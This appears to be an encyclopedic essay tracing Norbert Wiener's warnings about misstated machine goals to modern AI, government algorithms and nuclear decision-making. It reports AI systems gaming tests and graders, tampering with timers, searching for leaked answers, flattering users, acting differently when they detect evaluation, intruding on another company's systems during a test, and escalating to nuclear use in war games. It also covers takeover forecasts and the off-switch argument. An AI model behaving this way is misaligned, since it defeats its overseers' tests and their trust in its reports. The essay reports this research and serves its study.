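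Wiener expected people to get the purpose wrong because a person and a machine have so little in common, and instructions always leave a lot out. A servant sent to fetch water knows to keep the house dry without being told. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water for him. The broom keeps going after the tub is full, the boy can't remember the words that stop it, and he nearly drowns before the sorcerer comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a magic paw to wish for £200. Machinery at his son's factory then kills the son, and a man from the factory brings the father £200 in compensation.

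Wiener wrote in *God and Golem* that magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The requests in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw" go wrong in different ways. The apprentice's request was reasonable until the tub was full, and remembering one spell would have saved him. A spell to stop the paw would not have helped the father, because his son was dead before the father knew anything had happened.

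### The bottle factory

Wiener's own example was a bottle factory. If someone programs it for maximum production, he wrote, the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but suppose the factory makes 1,000 bottles a day and the owner can sell only 600. After 180 days, he has 72,000 unsold bottles. If he learns of the surplus after 10 days, he has 4,000 and can sell them within a week by halting production.

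The owner has made two mistakes. He asked for bottles when he wanted profit, and he waited six months to check. Correcting only the goal isn't enough. If he tells the computer to make exactly as many bottles as he sells, but the sales figures reach it six months late, the factory will still pile up 72,000 extra bottles when sales drop from 1,000 a day to 600. If he gets the figures promptly, even the wrong goal costs him very little.

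A faster machine makes any delay more harmful. A plant that made 10,000 bottles a day would have more than 72,000 unsold after eight days, before the ten-day report arrived.

This happened to the American stockbroker Knight Capital on August 1, 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new trading software to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server began sending orders without tracking which ones it had already filled. In 45 minutes the system made about 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost about $460 million. Its engineers could change the software at any time but, much like Wiener's patient with healthy muscles, they didn't know what was wrong. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

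Wiener wrote in *God and Golem* that people usually get what they want through feedback that "goes through us". They compare each intermediate result with what they hoped for, and turn back if necessary. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree. He thought less of failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, such as a pump that empties itself instead of bursting. They are useful against a danger already recognized, but of very little value against one nobody has thought of.

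### A slave both clever and obedient

Wiener also argued that slavery, besides being cruel, contradicts itself. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and subservient, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of Roman masters for this reason.

This isn't strictly a contradiction, because obedience concerns what someone is trying to do and intelligence concerns how well he can do it. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess far better than its makers, and its moves are still aimed only at winning.

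A weaker version of the paradox does hold. An assistant who does exactly what his employer says is dangerous when the employer speaks carelessly. An assistant who works out what the employer meant is more useful, but he must sometimes go against the employer's words, and if he is very clever, the employer may not be able to follow his reasons. More intelligence therefore reduces the danger from careless instructions but makes it harder for the employer to understand why the assistant departs from them.

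In *God and Golem* Wiener described the "gadget worshiper", a manager who admires machines partly because they never talk back. He pointed out that a machine will never reprove its master either, "even to the extent of a questioning glance".

### From misuse to loss of control

In the 1954 text of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener still thought the threat to society came "from what man makes of" machines. By 1960 he wrote that the machine domination Samuel Butler had predicted was coming "nearer and nearer".

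The change was more gradual than these quotations suggest. In the 1949 essay that *The New York Times* failed to print, Wiener had already written that any independence people gave to a learning machine was "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". The 1954 book also has the Monkey's Paw, which it likens to a machine that can't learn, because such a machine follows its program literally. It compares a machine that learns to the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill whoever lets him out of his bottle. Wiener wrote that a learning machine will "in no way be obliged" to decide as its owner would have.

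Wiener then had a real learning machine to worry about, Samuel's checkers program. He used the argument from speed to explain how people could lose control of a machine even if it had no will of its own and nobody was misusing it.

Wiener still blamed people too. In *God and Golem* he wrote that automatic machines are attractive partly because officials can pass responsibility for a terrible decision to a device that seems objective but that they don't understand. The book also dropped his 1954 distinction, because he now expected learning machines to be "similarly literal-minded", but his earlier view has held up better.

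### Early cases in games

In one form of this problem, called reward hacking, an AI system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its makers wanted. Early cases came largely from games and simulations. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy built a program that played Nintendo games by trying to raise certain numbers in the console's memory. It was bad at Tetris, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game and left it paused.

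In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could go in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

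These programs followed their instructions literally, just as Wiener described. They were also harmless, because their makers could see the mistake by watching a game. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the CoastRunners program could not have known it was doing anything wrong, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant it to be played.

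### Language models that cheat

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people want, so they are a much better test of whether machines pursue the wrong purpose only because they don't understand the right one. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's o3 model a range of programming and research tasks, one of which was to write a fast program for a certain calculation. o3's program took the correct answer from the grading software and interfered with the timer, so that it seemed to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

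o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general set of software tasks, but in every run of one research task. METR suggests that the difference may be partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference, and neither did telling it that the work would help scientists with real research. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts after being told about the research. METR knew of only one case of a person cheating like this on its tasks, although it paid people more for higher scores. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few people used them.

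*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating by AI models unusually easy to identify. It takes ordinary programming problems and changes the tests so that no honest solution can pass. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. Models are told to follow the written description rather than the tests, so a model whose program passes must have broken the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in one version built from real software projects, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with the same kind of change.

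In 1954 Wiener distinguished preferences, which training can change, from constraints, which it can't. He warned that a learning machine built to play chess may turn into a machine for some other task without notice unless the rules of chess are built in as constraints. An instruction not to edit the tests is only a preference. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests impossible to edit, that kind of cheating stopped, but models could still write programs that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made the models worse at honest work.

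The problem also occurs outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes tests in eight settings, five of which did not involve code. In one, a sales assistant has not met its quota and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service assistant must send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers checked whether it left the link out more often for angry customers. All the leading models they tested cheated at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and Anthropic's Claude models least.

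The best evidence on the cause comes from the same study, which compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. In every pair, the trained model cheated more, by 32% to 170%. The increase was far larger in the programming settings, which resemble the problems used in such training. This supports Wiener's main idea, since the purpose engineers give these models is in practice a score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't see the training, so they don't know whether the leading models had been rewarded for cheating or had just become better at noticing opportunities to cheat.

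The problem has not clearly gone away in more recent models. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave newer coding models 20 hard repairs from three large open-source projects, after removing the published solutions and cutting off internet access. Nearly every model searched for the solution at least once instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks they picked up the habit in training environments where the answers had accidentally been left accessible. Some of the searches counted could be innocent, such as looking through installed software, and the tasks were deliberately difficult. The study is therefore better evidence that the tendency is widespread than of how often it appears in everyday work.

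Other tests give much lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much more cheating on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, and a decline over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. The most alarming form of cheating, in which a model rewrites the program that computes its own reward, is rare. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models did this in fewer than 1% of trials, after training on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Further training against such behavior did not eliminate it, but the review cautions that these conditions may not arise naturally.

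In the most serious case so far, which no researcher had planned, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes METR's investigation, which found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

### Clearer instructions

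If the trouble lies in a badly stated purpose, stating it better should help. Sometimes it helps enormously:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Instructions to stop and report faulty tests | o3 | over 85% | 33% | Zhong and colleagues |
| A way to call in a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
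| A way to call in a person | o3 | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |

The successful changes gave the model something acceptable to do when it couldn't succeed honestly. This option is close to the questioning glance that Wiener's gadget worshiper didn't want. The changes don't work on every model, and they had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Threats may also reduce cheating. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant repeated one of METR's experiments and found that o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but when o3 was warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in only three runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision.

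Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that models cheated less when the instructions ruled out the particular trick. They point out that outside an experiment, nobody has a full list of the tricks to rule out. Wiener saw the same weakness in failsafe devices.

### Examples, feedback and understanding

Wiener assumed that someone would give the machine one goal, written in advance, but nobody does this with a language model. The model first learns from a huge amount of human writing, and companies then train it on people's judgments of its answers. Those judgments can cover thousands of things that no one would remember to put in a written goal, such as not flooding the house. This is a strong objection to the Monkey's Paw as a picture of modern AI, since a chatbot asked for £200 won't suggest killing someone's son to get it.

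But feedback is also a measure of success, and a machine can learn to do well on the measure without doing what people want. In experiments that OpenAI described in 2017, people compared pairs of short videos of simulated robots and chose the better one. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

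Something similar happened in April 2025 to a product with hundreds of millions of users, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and it began flattering people and agreeing with them far too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Users complained at once, so OpenAI, like the bottle manufacturer with a ten-day report, found out quickly that it had chosen a bad goal, and it withdrew the update within days.

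The other good objection is that modern models often understand what people mean. Wiener expected trouble because the machine and its owner would fail to communicate, and a model that can explain the owner's wishes back to him has largely removed that cause. Yet o3 produced a plan that, by its own account, went against the user's intention, so a model can evidently understand a purpose without pursuing it. Wiener's 1954 account fits this case better than his 1964 one, because the model is more like the genie, which understands the fisherman perfectly well, than like the literal-minded paw.

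The obvious response is to use this understanding by having one model check another for cheating and penalizing any it finds. METR warns that this may teach models to cheat in ways the checking model can't detect, and cites experiments in which that happened. A falling rate of cheating is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic's low scores may well reflect better training, since hidden cheating would still show up on tests like the impossible ones, where any pass counts as cheating. But most real tasks are possible, and on those a subtle cheat can look just like a solution.

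Wiener predicted the outcome correctly, though he gave no date and identified only part of the cause. People do give machines measures of success that differ from what they want, and capable machines exploit the difference, even without misunderstanding anyone. His claim that this leads to disaster also depends on people finding out too late, and in most cases so far they have found out in time.

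### Russell's alternative

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has done the most to make the 1960 passage well known. His essay in *Possible Minds* (2019), the collection in which Seth Lloyd criticized Wiener, is titled "The Purpose Put into the Machine", a phrase from the passage. Russell compares the problem to that of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then couldn't eat. He argues that AI research went wrong by building machines to pursue fixed objectives, which people are bound to state imperfectly, and that the consequences will get worse as machines become more capable.

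Wiener advised people to be quite sure of the purpose they give a machine. Russell thinks nobody can be, so he wants machines to be uncertain about it as well. Machines should try to satisfy people's preferences without assuming they know them, and treat what people do as evidence of those preferences.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, shows why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose that it is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of costing him 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

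0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the machine switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets the owner decide, and he knows whether the action is good or bad, he will allow it only if it is good. The expected value of waiting is then 0.6 × 10 = 6, so a machine that cares about the owner's interests will wait. If it were certain that the action was good, waiting would gain nothing.

This is a partial answer to the slave paradox, because the machine defers to its owner for an intelligent reason. However, it depends on the owner's judgment. If he makes the right decision with probability q, the value of waiting is

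0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4,

which is greater than 2 only if q is above 0.6. An owner who can't follow what a fast machine is doing may well fall below that. The machine would then serve him better, by its own calculation, if it ignored him. So the speed problem comes back even when the machine has the right purpose.

Engineers know how to train a model to get a high score, but they don't yet have a reliable way to make a large language model care about what people want while staying appropriately uncertain about what that is.

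### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's judgments, gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing development.

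Paul Christiano's reasoning is related to Wiener's. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the following week, describes the aim of alignment research as an AI that does what we ask in the way we mean it, which is nearly what Wiener asked for in 1960. Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

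Wiener's argument supports only part of this forecast. It gives a reason to expect machines to pursue the wrong goal and explains why people might notice too late. It doesn't show that a machine would become powerful enough to resist everyone who tried to stop it. That depends on how capable these systems become and what their owners let them control. Most of the cheating in the studies is far from that kind of resistance. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, because the models were open about it and the results usually failed in obvious ways.

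According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said in his lectures that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner gets into trouble because the figures reach him late, but he can at least believe them. If the factory could adjust its figures to suit whoever was reading them, he could not learn from a report every ten days how many bottles were in the warehouse.

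## Machines in government and war

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory mainly ruins himself, but a government or army that gives a machine the wrong purpose can ruin people who had no part in choosing that purpose. Wiener took up this danger early. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he quoted at length from a review of *Cybernetics* that Father Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, had published in *Le Monde* in December 1948.

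### The machine à gouverner

Dubarle saw no reason in principle why a state could not use a machine to govern, if machines could predict a pilot's course and choose a move in chess. The machine à gouverner, or governing machine, as he called it, would collect figures on production, markets and opinion, estimate what the population would probably do next, and pick the state's best response.

A state with Dubarle's machine would draw its power from information. In game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of conflict and cooperation, each player chooses a policy based on what the others might do. The state would be the best-informed player in every game at once. A farmer who wanted to hold back his grain, for example, would face a buyer who knew his debts, his neighbors' harvests and next month's likely price. Dubarle thought such a state could offer everyone a choice between "immediate ruin,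 or planned co-operation" without violence.

Wiener replied in 1954 that the danger came from the people using the machines, which was his general view of machines. Governing machines were "helpless by themselves", but a person or a group could use them to control everyone else. He also feared leaders who, even without such a machine, governed as if one had designed their methods. In this looser sense, he wrote, officials on both sides of the Cold War were already running a machine à gouverner by applying game theory mechanically. The looser version is hard to test because almost any rigid bureaucracy would count.

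Dubarle didn't expect his machine soon. Besides the large volume of data, he saw the technical problem that people change the rules of the game while playing it. Suppose a ministry notices that shops buy extra flour before a shortage, and programs a computer to release cheap flour from state reserves whenever sales rise. Once the shops work this out, they will buy early every month to get the cheap flour, and rising sales will no longer predict a shortage. Wiener's anti-aircraft prediction problem was easier because a pilot can't change the laws of motion in response to being predicted.

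Dubarle's example was the American presidential election of 1948. Gallup's final poll put Thomas Dewey five points ahead, but Harry Truman won by more than four. Part of the error supports Dubarle, because some voters changed their minds after Gallup had finished interviewing. Another part came from the interviewers, who chose whom to question within quotas and tended to find too many Republicans.

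He thought the rules could stay stable only if most people were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or trusted a few players enough to leave the decisions to them. He called the world state that might result "a world worse than hell for every clear mind".

Wiener had declined to apply cybernetics to economic and social problems for much the same reason. In *God and Golem*, he compared economics to the Queen's croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland* and thought the rules of economics changed significantly about every ten years. Rindzevičiūtė (2021), in *The Cybernetic Prediction*, concludes that he regarded using cybernetics to predict societies and economies as bad science. Planners in the East, the West and the global South still tried to use it for this purpose.

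### Chile's Project Cybersyn

One of the most ambitious attempts was in Chile, where Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over hundreds of companies in 1971. Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development corporation, asked the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer to help run them. Beer's plan, Project Cybersyn, was less centralized than Dubarle's machine. He wanted factories to solve their own problems and the government to hear only about the ones they couldn't solve.

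Factories sent figures such as output, stocks and absences to Santiago by telex. A mainframe program compared each figure with its expected range and tried to tell a random blip from a lasting change. If something looked wrong, a warning went first to the factory, which had a set time to fix the problem, and then to the next level of management after that time had passed. The historian Eden Medina found that by May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalized companies, with half of the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some degree.

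Cybersyn was most useful when truck owners went on strike in October 1972. Officials used its telex network to find out where goods were running short and which trucks were still available. They did this by exchanging messages, with little help from the computer's predictions. Chilean prices more than doubled in 1972 and rose even faster in 1973, amid strikes, shortages and a cutoff of American credit. Economic conditions were changing by the month, and a program that compared current cement output with last season's pattern could do little about that.

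The army overthrew Allende in September 1973, before Beer's team had finished Cybersyn. The system is therefore only weak evidence for Dubarle's doubt. It also gave nobody much control over the population, since the government that owned it could not stay in power.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler program and did far more harm. Australian welfare benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight. The tax office had income figures for the year, so the program divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

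Suppose a student lives only on benefits for half the year, then earns $26,000 in a job during the other half. The program averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, it calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. She gets a demand for $5,525 that she does not owe.

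Officials had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand. At its height, the automated scheme sent about that many letters a week, and people had to disprove the debts with payslips that could be years old. The government demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. In November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then another A$475 million in 2025. A royal commission heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2023 it called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

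This case strongly supports Wiener's reply to Dubarle. Dividing by 26 takes no intelligence, and the program did harm only because officials used it to demand money. Dubarle expected the state to win because it knew more than anyone else. The Australian state knew less than the people it was accusing, who at least remembered when they had worked, but it won because they bore the burden of proof.

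The officials also had better information than the owner of the bottle factory. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal overturned debts calculated this way. The department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have affected the whole scheme, and kept averaging income for more than two years. Faster feedback would not have helped, because the officials were ignoring the feedback they had.

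### Surveillance and persuasion

Recognizing people is easier than predicting an economy, because people who see what the state is measuring can change what they buy much more easily than they can change their faces.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared reports of unrest in China with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After protests, local governments bought more facial-recognition technology. Places that had bought more then saw fewer protests in weather that would normally have brought people out. The study doesn't show whether people had become content or just afraid, and the cameras may have arrived with more police. Still, it suggests that a state can gain control over people without solving Dubarle's problem of prediction.

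Dubarle also imagined a skilled player "paralyzing the consciousness of the masses". Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested a much milder kind of influence in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In their study, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the arguments to each person had much less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

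Chatbots have a real but limited effect on voters. In an experiment before the 2024 American election, published in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), talking to a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, which most voters have no reason to do. A party's opponents can use the same models. Dubarle's player would need to keep rivals from answering, so persuasion is most dangerous where a government already controls what people can read.

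### A victory on points

Claude Shannon suggested that his chess machine might be a first step toward a machine that evaluates military situations. In 1954, Wiener called this possibility an imminent danger, not "moonshine." In his 1960 *Science* article, he thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. He also thought that simpler automatic devices were probably already in use.

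Wiener pointed out that a machine could not learn to fight a nuclear war from real experience, because enough wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity first. The weapons would also have changed in the meantime. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, it might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival.

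If a war game gives one point for each enemy city destroyed and takes one away for each city lost, a first strike that destroys 50 cities and loses 40 scores 50 − 40 = 10. Peace scores 0, so a machine that has learned to win will strike. If each lost city takes away two points instead, the strike scores 50 − 80 = −30, and the machine will wait. Somebody has to choose the penalty, and Wiener argued in *God and Golem* that nobody was qualified to, because "there are no experts in atomic warfare". He also expected people who underestimated the damage to have an advantage, because they would look patriotic and because generals and missile companies would have little to do if everyone agreed that nuclear war was senseless.

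By 1964 Wiener assumed that the United States and Russia, or at least one of them, were "toying with the idea" of letting learning machines decide when to launch. He gave no evidence, but the Soviet Union later did two things that came fairly close to this.

According to a 1990 report by a White House intelligence board, the KGB used a computer model to judge whether the Soviet Union was becoming vulnerable to an American nuclear attack. The model combined some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into one score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. The KGB considered 60 safe. The score had fallen to 45 by 1984, and if it fell below 40, the KGB was to tell the leadership that it could not guarantee the country's security. A model like this can easily turn its makers' fears into a number that looks objective. The KGB's model was not a learning machine,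 however, and its role was only advisory.

The other was Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Once the leadership activated it in a crisis, it would check for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire to the remaining missiles. The Soviets had considered a version without the officers and rejected it. Wiener was right that a government would consider automating the decision to fire, although Perimeter followed fixed rules and left the last step to people.

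### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Software simulating an attack had got into the live warning system.

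On June 3, 1980, displays showed a number of incoming missiles that kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no missiles, so officers concluded that the alarm was false. Engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

In the best-known case, on September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

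A hypothetical example shows why he was probably right. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm like this one was 1 in 1,000. Even if the satellites never missed an attack, the alarm would have been 100 times as likely to be false as real. If only one attack in 20 would begin with five missiles, the alarm would have been 2,000 times as likely to be false as real.

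A computer could easily do this sum, but only if someone had told it beforehand how a real attack would begin and how far to trust the satellites, two points that Petrov thought of himself within minutes. This reliance on being told beforehand is the weakness Wiener saw in failsafe devices.

In all three cases, people looked for evidence outside the system that was raising the alarm, but they do not deserve all the credit. In 1979 and 1980 they relied on a second set of instruments that was working properly. People had also let the simulated attack into the live system. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for the radars.

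### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now test what Wiener feared by having language models play war games. An early study put five models in charge of countries in a simulated 14-day crisis and gave them 27 possible actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five escalated, some suddenly and as far as nuclear weapons.

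Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, at random, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

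At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents pushed already extreme choices further up the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

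GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game that had no deadline, but when there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. A tester who had tried only the games without deadlines would have thought it restrained. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of other details in those scenarios.

The closest test of Wiener's worry about scoring is by Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Nine models advised a country in the last round of what the prompt called an academic game, after nine rounds of rising tension. Only their side had nuclear weapons. Launching them guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. The rates at which some of the models launched, in 30 runs each in English, were:

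| Model | When losing | When level | When already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

The last column is the most informative, because a side that was already winning gained only certainty by launching. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek behaved as Wiener expected of a machine told to win. The Claude models often considered something the rules left out, which he thought a literal-minded machine could not do. When Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral words and in 11 of the other 17.

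This restraint depended on the language in which the model was told to reason. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised Sonnet's launch rate when already winning from 40% to 93%, while the same prompt with an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37%. A general would not expect the language of a model's reasoning to affect whether it recommends a nuclear launch. Touchent suggests that the difference arises because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims.

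A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, in many versions and five times each, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were much more common, and the share of answers choosing either a threat or a strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

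Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the benchmark figure is a share of answers, while Payne's is a share of whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If each of 31 choices had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%, of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks. Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent who kept escalating, while the models in the benchmark gave advice on a single decision, with no score kept. If so, that supports Wiener's view that the danger lay in playing to win by the rules of a game.

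The models were also inconsistent. The five answers to an escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and 24% of the time a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. They had no human experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows how people would have compared.

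### Keeping people in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. No government is known to have let a learning machine decide when to launch, so the strong form of Wiener's 1960 prediction has not come true.

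A promise that a human will make the final decision doesn't cover what information that person sees. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could change how they process, check and present information. If one AI system had filtered both the satellite and radar data, an officer in Petrov's position might have had no independent source to check. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into working safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is being integrated without the safeguards and calls for every nuclear state to review its systems.

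Governments may also have a reason to want less human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would carry out a threat that could destroy both countries. The threat is easier to believe if a machine will carry it out automatically, even when the alarm is false.

Wiener's older fear, that a small group would use machines to control everyone else, also applies to ordinary armies. A general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd needs many people to obey, and some may refuse. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that as machines replace those people, one hacker, one plotter or one faulty AI system could end up controlling a decisive share of a country's forces. He proposes three kinds of protection borrowed from nuclear weapons: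 verifying that orders are genuine, limiting how much of the force any one person or system can control, and requiring more than one party to approve an order or letting those who receive it refuse if it is illegal. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their own control. They often resist the third because it limits what they can order, and adopting it usually requires their consent.

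## Remote work and artificial senses

Wiener was more hopeful about communication than about government and war. In chapter V of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he discussed a 1905 Rudyard Kipling story in which airships cross the Atlantic in a night and have connected the whole world. He thought Kipling had focused on moving people and neglected the transport of "language and ideas". Someone who can see a distant place and give orders there can do much of what they would do in person, so a message can often replace a journey. Wiener even argued that sending a human being by telegraph was not absurd in principle, though he admitted that scanning a body would tend to destroy it.

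### The architect in Europe

His practical example was an architect in Europe supervising construction of a building in the United States. The architect draws his plans as usual and sends them by Ultrafax, an RCA system that transmitted pages by television methods. Someone on the site photographs the work once or several times a day and sends him the pictures the same way. He replies by telephone, Ultrafax or teletypewriter. Wiener assumed the site would have enough builders and clerks, so the messages replace only the architect's travel.

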